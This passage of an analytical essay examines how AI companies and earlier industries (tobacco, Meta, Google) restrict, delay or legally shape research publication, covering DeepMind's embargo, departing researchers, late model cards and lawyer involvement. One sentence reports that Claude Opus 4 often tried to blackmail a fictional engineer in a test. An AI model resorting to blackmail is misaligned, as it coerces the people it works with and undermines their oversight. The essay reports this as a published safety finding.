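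According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind withheld comparisons that put its Gemini models in a bad light and blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems so as not to seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identified OpenAI as the competitor. Readers lose information in both cases, even though the second kind of block also protects a competitor. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", so people who cared about such work had a reason to leave or change subject.

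DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the changes were meant to help researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending time on papers that would not get approval. This person also said DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block work on security flaws, but released it after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws.

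DeepMind researchers had published both of the attacks on OpenAI's models described above, which supports that last point. The number of papers is less reassuring, because a lab could publish hundreds and still hold back the few that compare its main product unfavourably with a rival's. However, the claims about blocked papers come from a handful of anonymous people, some of whom had left, and nobody has published the papers, so the suppression of unflattering results is less well established than the embargo.

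The Next Web also reported that the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, had warned that the restrictions would slow AI innovation. That may well be true, but a small company that benefits from Google's free research would naturally object to losing it.

Google reorganised the lab in August 2026. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive after model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president, according to AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) in Deccan Chronicle. There is no public sign that the embargo has changed since.

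But the lab has changed what it studies. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times finding that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and more than two million researchers have used it. Moving scientists to other work can reduce what a lab publishes more than any embargo, without a reviewer having to refuse a paper.

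### Two researchers who left

Miles Brundage, who announced his departure from OpenAI in October 2024, had helped write the publication review rules that he eventually found too restrictive. The summary at the top of his departure post lists "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving. He also wanted to be less biased, and wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He could not say which reason mattered most.

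His complaint was narrower than a charge of censorship. He didn't describe a blocked paper, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. He thought being outside the industry was an advantage more often in policy research than in safety and security work. One difficulty for insiders, he wrote, was that others often dismissed their calls for urgent action as hype, and even a generous review policy would not have solved that.

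Brundage also said he wanted to study how a company can prove its systems are safe while protecting valuable information that others could misuse. He compared this to arms control, where a country may have to reveal secrets to show it is keeping an agreement. If someone found a good method, companies would have a weaker excuse for withholding safety evidence.

Nicholas Carlini was more critical of his employer. He had worked on the paper about memorised text that Google's lawyers softened, and he left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He thought security research should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He kept the details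 of his complaints private.

A researcher as well known as Carlini could overcome reviewers' objections, and he had other job offers if he failed. His steady publications made the process look easier than it was. A less well-known researcher would probably have given up, and outsiders would have seen only that they published less.

Carlini went to Anthropic, which seemed to share his view that a company should keep its methods for building better models private but publish what it learns about safety. That distinction is sensible, although many findings belong in both categories. Carlini admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

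### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Delay matters most when people are already using the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, a document that explains how a company built and tested a model. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations had helped test them.

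A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it. Google published a simplified, six-page model card three weeks after the release. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had not yet needed a card because the company considered it an experimental release. Google did label the model a preview, but the public could use it and was exposed to any risks from the first day.

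In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The lawmakers had the better argument about timing, because a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use a model.

Nobody has shown that publication review caused the delay. Google may have been short of staff, or may have prioritized the launch over the paperwork. But Google said it had finished the pre-release tests, so it could at least have published a short summary of them on the day of release. OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card.

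The dispute was possible only because a model card has an obvious due date, so outsiders could count the days from the launch. An ordinary research paper has no such date, so a company can hold one for weeks or years without outsiders noticing.

### How a good reason can cover a bad one

A paper about a model's weakness can create security and competitive problems and embarrass the company at the same time. Suppose a researcher finds an attack that makes her company's model give forbidden answers in 60 of 100 attempts, while the same attack works on a rival's model in only 20. Her paper also explains which part of her company's safety filter lets the attack through.

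The security team wants to hold the paper until engineers have fixed the filter. The product team doesn't want competitors to learn how the filter works. The communications team wants to avoid a headline saying the model is three times as easy to break as its rival. All three can agree to delay the paper, and the company only has to record the security reason, which is true.

The reasons for holding back the paper differ in what they require. Security requires removing the wording of the attack and waiting for a repair. Protecting the trade secret requires a vaguer description of the filter. Neither requires hiding the figures of 60 and 20 after the repair, because they are of little use to an attacker. Suppose the engineers finish the repair in eight weeks and the attack then works in 5 of 100 attempts. If the company is still holding the whole paper four months later, the most likely explanation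 is embarrassment.

A reviewer may have a safety reason to delay a paper about an attack even after the company has repaired the flaw. The repair might fail against small variations of the attack, or customers might still be running the old version. The reviewer could state that concern and set a date to reconsider. The 90-day custom in security research works partly because the people who found the flaw decide when to publish, whereas inside a company the party that the paper would embarrass decides. Similar doubts about motive arise when companies redact outside evaluators' reports.

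### What companies disclose about their rules

None of the four large US developers compared below appears to publish the rules its reviewers apply to research papers. Their public statements are much broader. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) each describe a general approach to publishing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would be careful about what it released openly. That October, The Information reported that Meta had added a review step for papers from FAIR, its long-established research lab, which had been known for publishing freely.

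| Company | Public position on publishing | What staff or journalists have described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Expects safety and security concerns to reduce its general publishing, but to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important | Several versions of an internal policy, which Brundage helped write |
| Anthropic | Generally does not publish work that makes models more capable | Safety research treated as something to share, according to Carlini |
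| Google DeepMind | Says its policies preserve researchers' ability to publish | A six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, and often several approvals |
| Meta | Says it will be careful about what it releases openly | An extra review for FAIR's papers |

In their stated policies, OpenAI and Anthropic make the most useful distinction, between research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. But neither company says who decides what happens to a paper that does both, how long a review may take, or whether an author can appeal. Google DeepMind has the most specific known rule, but the public learned of it from a newspaper.

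Companies are more open about how staff can raise concerns internally. OpenAI has published its policy on this, and Anthropic has described its own channels, which include an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. Anyone can look up how an employee would warn a manager about a dangerous model. But if reviewers hold that employee's paper on the subject for a year, nobody outside can tell whether they followed the company's rules.

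## Lawyers in the research process: tobacco companies and Meta

Lawyers can influence research long before there is a draft to submit for publication review. They can advise against studying a question, or tell researchers not to collect or keep certain data. They can commission a study themselves so that the company can later claim attorney-client privilege over it. They can also edit the conclusions of an internal report that nobody planned to publish.

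In the invented study of a medical chatbot, the team found the 12% failure rate only because it sorted the conversations by whether the user mentioned an illness. If a lawyer had advised against sorting them, the team would have had only the 3% figure, and reviewers would have had nothing to cut.

### The incentive not to know

A company facing a lawsuit is usually worse off if its own files show that it knew about the harm. US courts can hold a company liable even for dangers it didn't know about but should have. But proof that it knew makes fault easier to show and can lead a jury to award extra damages as punishment.

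Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its product injures people. If it doesn't investigate and the product is harmful, it will pay $40 million in damages, so not investigating costs it $20 million on average. A study would cost $1 million. If the study found harm, the company could fix the product and owe no damages, or leave it alone and pay $100 million, because the people suing would have the study. If the fix costs $30 million, investigating is cheaper, at an average of $16 million (1 + 0.5 × 30). If the fix costs $60 million, investigating costs $31 million on average, so the company saves money by not doing the study.

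These numbers are made up, but they suggest that companies have good reason to study faults they can repair cheaply, and much less reason to study a danger that comes from whatever makes the product sell, as nicotine did for cigarettes.

### How lawyers directed tobacco research

Much of what the public knows about lawyers' role in tobacco research comes from leaks and lawsuits. In 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of papers on documents from Brown and Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and its parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT). *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the series, drew on material from an anonymous source, Congress and a former BAT officer. Someone who leaks documents chooses which ones to leak, so the series could not establish how typical these documents were.

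One paper in the series, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how the industry's lawyers helped select outside research projects and concluded that scientific merit played little part. A companion paper covered internal research. In 1979 a Brown and Williamson lawyer proposed that BAT's scientific reports come in through the law department, which would strengthen a claim of privilege. In 1985 he suggested clearing out some research files as "deadwood" and said staff should make no notes about it.

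Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a laboratory result secret just by sending a lawyer a copy. But an opponent who hasn't seen a document has trouble challenging a claim that it is privileged, and even a weak claim can cause a long delay. When the US government sued the tobacco companies, they withdrew many privilege claims after challenges, and the court rejected others, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection*.

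The Justice Department filed that case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in 1999 under a law aimed at organised crime. The case gave the public a much fuller record than the leaks had. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses over about nine months and ruled in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), has separate sections on research projects that involved the industry's lawyers and on the "Lawyers' Special Accounts". She also found that various companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", partly to protect themselves in court and to avoid regulation (quoted in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*, 2009).

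Kessler was especially hard on the lawyers. In a passage reprinted in Mooney's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that they "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". She added that they vetted papers, paid friendly scientific witnesses and ran policies for destroying documents. Some destruction continued during the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Philip Morris received a $2.75 million penalty after eleven executives broke an order to preserve documents.

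The lawyers also worried about what staff believed. Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* describes a 1970 letter in which an outside lawyer warned Brown and Williamson about staff comments that seemed to show employees thought smoking was an established health hazard.

At a trial in Minnesota, the state's lead lawyer questioned a tobacco scientist about legal advice on research, in connection with a memo that offered to have authors rewrite "objectionable" sections of reports. The scientist said he saw nothing improper in lawyers advising on a report, especially an ambiguous one, and a defence lawyer complained that people were taking documents out of context (Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*). Lawyers can improve ambiguous wording, but that doesn't explain why they would choose the experiments.

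Kessler found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In 2009 an appeals court upheld her finding of liability against every defendant except two industry bodies that had already disbanded (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*).

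### Victor DeNoble's rats

Of the tobacco scientists, Victor DeNoble held the position most like an AI safety researcher's. Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to help make cigarettes safer. The company wanted a chemical relative of nicotine that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart, and DeNoble set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, to test candidates on rats. For about two years he could not discuss the details with other company scientists. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* is his sworn account of this work for the government's case.

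In DeNoble's main experiment, a rat could press either of two levers. One did nothing, and the other pumped nicotine into the rat's vein. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage rats to press, which made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine itself. DeNoble's team managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and kept pressing it, and they pressed more often when the team reduced the dose.

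The team then tested why the rats pressed the lever for nicotine. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain did not take nicotine, but rats given a drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body kept taking it. This meant that the rats were pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on their brains.

The experiment used about 18 rats, and they worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine. DeNoble testified that he had not designed it to test whether nicotine is addictive. Animals giving themselves a drug is a typical sign that people may abuse it, but it isn't enough to prove addiction. Press reports in 1994 that he had concluded nicotine was addictive therefore overstated his findings.

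DeNoble submitted a paper for internal approval in autumn 1982. His managers reviewed it, and he thought the legal department in New York did too. The company approved it in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review. In July, two months before publication, his managers told him to withdraw it. He did not clearly remember the reason, but thought they had said the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. They also cancelled his presentation at a scientific meeting.

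Lawyers had arrived at his laboratory in early 1983 and stayed for about six months, copying documents. His managers said they were there because the industry faced the threat of lawsuits. The law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon also wrote Philip Morris a legal analysis, labeled "Attorney Work Product", of the studies by DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*.

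Philip Morris objected to only some of DeNoble's results. He also found that rats' behaviour didn't change when he stopped giving them regular doses of nicotine, which suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. A manager wrote in a memo that this work was the most important for Philip Morris and the industry. DeNoble said it was the only study that the company encouraged him to publish.

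Managers also asked DeNoble to review public-health reports on addiction as if he were an outside academic. They wanted a response for public use that left out everything the company had learned in its own laboratory, including his results.

Another line of research had more obvious commercial value. DeNoble's team found that acetaldehyde, a chemical in cigarette smoke, made low doses of nicotine much more rewarding to rats. Executives discussed using the finding in a product they would sell first in South America, though DeNoble did not know whether they ever did. The company supported the research but kept it secret. Managers feared that people would misinterpret the work if it got out, so in September 1983 they suggested moving it to Switzerland or a university, or firing the team and rehiring its members as contractors.

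That November the company's president and a senior lawyer, Fred Newman, came to visit. The president asked whether the demonstration meant that nicotine was addictive, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. Newman asked whether a government agency would use the same test. When he heard that it would, he said, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!"

The company told the team in January 1984 to expand its laboratories, but shut the work down without warning on April 5. DeNoble's manager told him to stop the experiments and kill the animals. The explanation was that the work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation". This was unusually frank, because the company did not claim to have found an error in the research.

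DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. He submitted two papers anyway in 1986 and presented some results at conferences. A company lawyer wrote to him twice, the second time threatening action if he did it again. One paper had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the other, on rats dosing themselves, as he had done once before. He said he accepted that companies hold back research to secure patents, but this paper "had nothing to do with the product".

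DeNoble told Congress about the work on April 28, 1994. The letters survive, and the journal's editor confirmed that the company had forced the first withdrawal, so much of the story doesn't depend on his memory. According to Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*, Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published. He did publish one in 1981. The company would not comment on the withdrawn paper.

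Jack Henningfield, a government addiction researcher, said the withdrawal had set the field back by at least six years. He knew DeNoble and had received a draft of the paper, so he was not a detached judge. Still, his estimate gives some idea of how long one missing paper can delay research.

### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta that October), gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and the authorities. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt, and that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. These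 objections are reasonable, but they also justify a larger study.

Four years later, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers who had studied users of the company's virtual-reality headsets, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had responded to Haugen's leak by tightening legal control. The *Washington Post* reported that lawyers had suggested that researchers involve them in sensitive work so that legal privilege would protect it, and avoid words such as "illegal".

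Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, the team's boss ordered the recording and the written record of what the teenager said deleted.

Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including on youth safety, but that count doesn't show which questions the lawyers took out of the studies. Meta also said that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could justify deleting a recording, but it is a poor reason to lose all trace of the allegation, which researchers could have noted without identifying the child.

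### What the courts decided about Meta's lawyers

The best evidence about Meta's lawyers comes from a suit the District of Columbia filed in 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them privately and ruled for the District in October 2025 (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

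The documents were messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending a large group of federal lawsuits in California over social media's effects on young people. In two of them, the researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

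The last document concerned legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The researchers had planned to give the presentation to Meta's executives, not to the public. If lawyers weakened it, the people who could fix the problem would have learned less about it.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, including that Meta had given up privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked. But she accepted that the "crime-fraud exception" applied. This exception removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, as she read the law, some other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in the California cases.

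Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and Williams wrote in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta did anything wrong. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). This could be true even if lawyers stopped studies from being carried out, because those studies would have produced no findings.

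Tobacco companies had faced the same argument about privilege. Frontline's *Plantiff v. Liggett Group* reproduces part of an opinion in which Judge Lee Sarokin applied the crime-fraud exception to industry documents. An appeals court overturned his order in 1992 and took him off the case.

Judges have disagreed about Meta too. The day after Williams's ruling, the people suing Meta in California told the federal judge there that the company deserved sanctions (Atkins, 2025, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Alleged Atty-Advice Fraud*). But in January 2026, a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*).

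In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), business groups asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse the Washington ruling because they worried it would make ordinary legal advice risky. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Advice about careless writing is common, and companies need to be able to ask for it. Removing a result because an investigator might use it is different, since the result may be accurate.

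The appeals court refused to intervene on July 16, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Meta had to show a "clear and indisputable error", so the refusal does not mean the court fully endorsed Williams's reasoning. The refusal left Meta with opposite rulings in Washington and California, and neither ruling decides whether the company harmed teenagers or deceived the public.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

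Like the tobacco companies, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own products and could be sued over what it shows. But their incentive to avoid finding such evidence probably varies by subject. A developer has good reason to look for tricks that make its model give forbidden answers, because it can often fix them without making the product less appealing. It has less reason to study whether a warm, flattering chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, if the same qualities keep them subscribing. A researcher studying that dependence would be in a position much closer to DeNoble's.

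However, AI companies publish far more unfavorable findings about their own products than tobacco companies did. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. Such results carry limited legal risk because nobody was harmed. OpenAI took a greater risk that October when it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people.

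Tobacco companies also spent decades denying that their products were dangerous, so any internal document admitting it was highly damaging. AI executives warn about their technology in public, and Anthropic did so in its prospectus. A memo stating that AI might be dangerous would therefore surprise nobody, although one stating that a particular product was hurting a particular group of users could still surprise people.

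Disclosure laws are another difference. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents to the state. But the law mainly covers catastrophic risks, so it would do little to make public a study like Meta's on teenagers' mental health.

No public document appears to show lawyers at a leading AI lab choosing safety researchers' questions or telling them not to collect results. The closest example is Nicholas Carlini's 2021 email about Google's lawyers, who softened his paper on memorised text and had a finding removed. That was serious interference, but the researchers had already done the study and knew its results. Meta also develops large AI models, but the documents in the Washington case concern its social media research.

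The lack of documents is only weak evidence that such control doesn't happen. Lawsuits made millions of internal tobacco documents public, and the European Environment Agency has pointed out that the public can't see inside most industries this way. Even at Meta, a record exists only because researchers wrote to each other about what the lawyers had told them.

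## Rules on wording, spokespeople and reporting lines

The Meta researchers' messages became evidence because the researchers had written down in plain words what the lawyers told them. Companies often train staff to write more guardedly than that as part of messaging discipline, which also includes rules on who may talk to reporters, give talks or post online. Even without a rule, a company can influence what researchers say by choosing who manages them.

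### Google's "Communicate with Care" training

The best-documented example of how a large company can shape what its employees write comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. The evidence in that case concerns business deals rather than AI safety.

In 2008, while regulators were examining Google's advertising deal with Yahoo, Google executives sent staff a confidential memo about wording, according to San Jose Inside's *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*. They warned that regulators or competitors might seize on careless words, and told employees to avoid speculation and sarcasm, to "think twice" before writing to each other about "hot topics", and not to comment until they had all the facts.

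Some of the guidance told staff which words to avoid. In court filings reposted as *Google Trains Its Employees To Shield Emails And Other Documents From Review*, the plaintiffs quoted instructions to avoid "markets", "market shares", "dominance", "scale" and "network effects". Staff writing their goals could consider "most popular, most used" instead. After taking the course, one employee remarked that they had been using many such words, including "leverage", in emails without much thought.

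Google also taught staff to include lawyers in emails about sensitive issues. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) describes a slide from the company's 2015 orientation for new employees, with speaker notes on how to make such an email privileged by adding a company lawyer, marking it as privileged and asking the lawyer for advice. The department objected that the trainers did not discuss whether the sender needed any advice.

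Many employees evidently treated asking a lawyer for advice as a formality. In July 2019 a product manager wrote to two supervisors about a deal with the phone maker LG, labelled the email privileged and asked a lawyer to "advise as needed". The lawyer never replied. In another thread that year, a director wanted someone to add a lawyer and "make it ACP by asking for advice", meaning attorney-client privileged. When one employee asked colleagues to end an email discussion, another suggested copying in a lawyer instead. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also put a privilege label on an email to a colleague about an upcoming press story. He asked the general counsel for advice in the email and apparently got no answer.

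By June 2021 Google had withheld 81,122 documents on which a lawyer was merely copied. It later dropped its privilege claims over tens of thousands of documents, in some cases only after the government had questioned the employees concerned.

### Google's defence and the judge's view

Google called the accusations baseless. It told the court that the government had misread three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents, and that in context the slides were legitimate guidance on how to ask for legal advice. It added that employees naturally copy in lawyers because much of its business raises questions about contracts and privacy. It also said it was discussing with the government which of the disputed emails were privileged, according to Euronews (2022).

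This is partly persuasive, because some of the training was for people negotiating deals that European regulators were already investigating, and they had good reason to consult a lawyer. But it doesn't explain why staff asked for a lawyer to make a thread privileged, or why they rarely followed up with lawyers who didn't answer.

Judge Amit Mehta at first found the labelling "eyebrow raising" but probably not something he could punish, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. He then considered about 16,000 emails to which the copied lawyer had never replied. In a sample of 210, 12% were not privileged. At that rate, Google was wrongly withholding about 1,920 of the emails, and Mehta ordered the company to check the rest itself, as the law firm Proskauer (2022) explained. The other 88% of the sample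 stayed privileged, which suggests that many of the requests for advice were real.

Mehta was much harsher in August 2024, when he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. He criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" and wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". The ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* also reports that since 2008 Google had deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and that it continued after receiving a legal notice to preserve evidence. Mehta again imposed no sanctions, because he could rule against Google without guessing what the missing chats contained, but he warned that the company "may not be so lucky in the next one".

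Another judge, James Donato, went further and thought it fair to tell a jury that it could hold the missing chats against Google. Benjamin Edelman, a critic of Google who used to work at Microsoft, quotes him in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. In *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, Edelman adds that Google's trainers had called chat "better than email" because the company didn't retain it in the same way.

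### How guarded writing weakens a safety record

No public document appears to show an AI company using this kind of training to hide a safety finding. But employees who learn to write guardedly about one subject may well do so about others, and the invented study of a medical chatbot illustrates what they could leave out.

A safety team might find that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12% of the tests where the user was already ill. If the team has learned to avoid words like "dangerous", it might write in its memo that some responses "did not fully meet guidelines in certain health contexts". An executive who skims fifty memos a week would have no reason to stop at that one. If an engineer searches the company's files for "dangerous advice" a year later to find out whether anyone had noticed the problem before, they won't find the memo.

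If the team also copies in a lawyer and labels the memo privileged, colleagues may hesitate to forward it, because sharing privileged material widely can weaken the company's claim to keep it secret. The people who write the chatbot's health instructions might then never see the 12% figure. If the team argues about the figure in a chat that disappears after a day, nobody can later check why the company decided to ignore it.

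The advice not to comment before having all the facts could do the most harm. It suits a salesperson who is tempted to boast, but safety staff rarely have all the facts when a warning is most useful. The 12% failure rate comes from only 24 failures in 200 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 17%. Even 8% is many times the rate for other users. The team could spend months learning more, but it already knows enough to raise the alarm.

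Some advice on wording would improve the record. Lawyers could reasonably teach staff to replace dramatic words with numbers or exact descriptions. "The bot is killing people," for example, is false if nobody has died, and a manager who notices the exaggeration may dismiss the rest of the memo. Google's suggestion to write "most popular" instead of "dominant" doesn't meet that standard, because the new term is no more precise and is harder for a regulator to use.

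### Who may speak in public

Large companies commonly tell employees to refer reporters to the press office, to get approval before giving a talk about their work, and to make clear that personal posts are their own views. The leading AI companies don't appear to publish their full rules on any of this. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns forbids leaking to the media, which is different from giving an opinion.

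Google's older, public guidelines on how staff should communicate date from 2019, the year after employees walked out over the company's treatment of women. Staff could raise concerns and "respectfully question and debate the company's activities", Personnel Today reported, but should speak with good information and not assume they had the full story. That caution resembles the 2008 memo's and is hard for a junior employee to satisfy, since managers usually know more and can always say so. Google also planned to hire a team to moderate its internal forums. It may have changed these rules since.

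The best recent evidence about social media comes from journalists. Curi counted the freedom to post on X among the perks of elite researchers, along with favourable terms for receiving their shares. These researchers can "share triumphs, trash rivals" and comment on the AI race. Because this freedom is a perk rather than a right, a company can give it to the people it most wants to keep and offer less to everyone else.

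Letting staff post their opinions also does little to make a measured finding public if the press office handles all questions about it. Suppose the company in the invented case announces that its chatbot avoided dangerous advice in 97% of tests. If a reporter could phone the researcher who ran the tests, the reporter might ask whether the result was the same for people who were already ill. A press officer may not know the answer and has little reason to find out. The company could let its staff post whatever they liked about AI policy on X and still keep the 12% from the public.

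### The dispute in OpenAI's economic research team

In the invented case, policy staff only comment on a finished draft. They have much more influence if the researchers report to them, because they can then decide which questions the team studies and whom to promote.

When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek, citing WIRED. At least one other member of his team left around that time.

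The team worked under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. He reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane had worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and was best known as an expert in damage control. The people measuring AI's effects on employment ultimately worked for Lehane, whose job gave him an obvious interest in good news on the subject.

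Anonymous insiders said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on economic harms such as job losses and preferred to promote positive results. One such result was that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. But the same change can both save time and eliminate jobs. If ten clerks each save an hour of an eight-hour day, nine can do all the work. The employer might keep all ten and get more done, or might let one go. A company that publishes the time saved but omits the job losses can mislead legislators even if its figures are accurate.

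After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company puts AI into the world and is therefore "expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should publish a paper on job losses together with a plan to help the people affected, which would be better than the paper alone. It could also mean that economists should consider how a finding will affect the company before they release it, which is close to Cunningham's complaint.

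OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. That may be true, but a team can grow and still publish less bad news. The public accounts do not identify a specific study that OpenAI blocked. It is also reasonable for a chief economist to report to the head of global affairs, since governments are among the main readers of economic research. But the reporting line creates a conflict of interest, and the departures suggest that at least one economist thought it was affecting the work. Miles Brundage had left a year earlier, partly for more freedom to publish.

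Cunningham went to METR, where he could study AI without answering to the company that sold it, but he gave up his access to OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT.

### Google moves its responsibility team

Google made a similar but larger change in 2026. News came out in late August that it was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, of roughly 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September.

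The team does more technical work than OpenAI's economists. It tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Wall Street Journal report, staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

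Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said it would keep its direction, staff numbers, computing power and access to DeepMind, and that Google would go on supporting outside publication of its research. Outsiders can partly check the promise about publication by counting papers, but only the staff can tell whether they still see new models early enough to influence them.

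Two years earlier Google had argued for the opposite arrangement. Its *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That is still a good reason to keep testers in the lab. But Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group, so it has never kept all of this work in one place.

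Testers who report to the managers racing to release Gemini have a conflict of interest, so there is a reasonable case for moving them out of the lab. Reporting to global affairs creates a different conflict, because that department has to persuade governments and the public that Google's models are safe, and the testers produce much of the evidence. Suppose they find that a new model gives useful help with a pathogen in 4 of 50 attempts. Lab managers might press them to accept a quick fix so the launch can go ahead. Global affairs managers have less to gain from an early launch but more to gain from a reassuring description of those four failures. A group that reported to neither, such as one under a committee of the board, would avoid both pressures.

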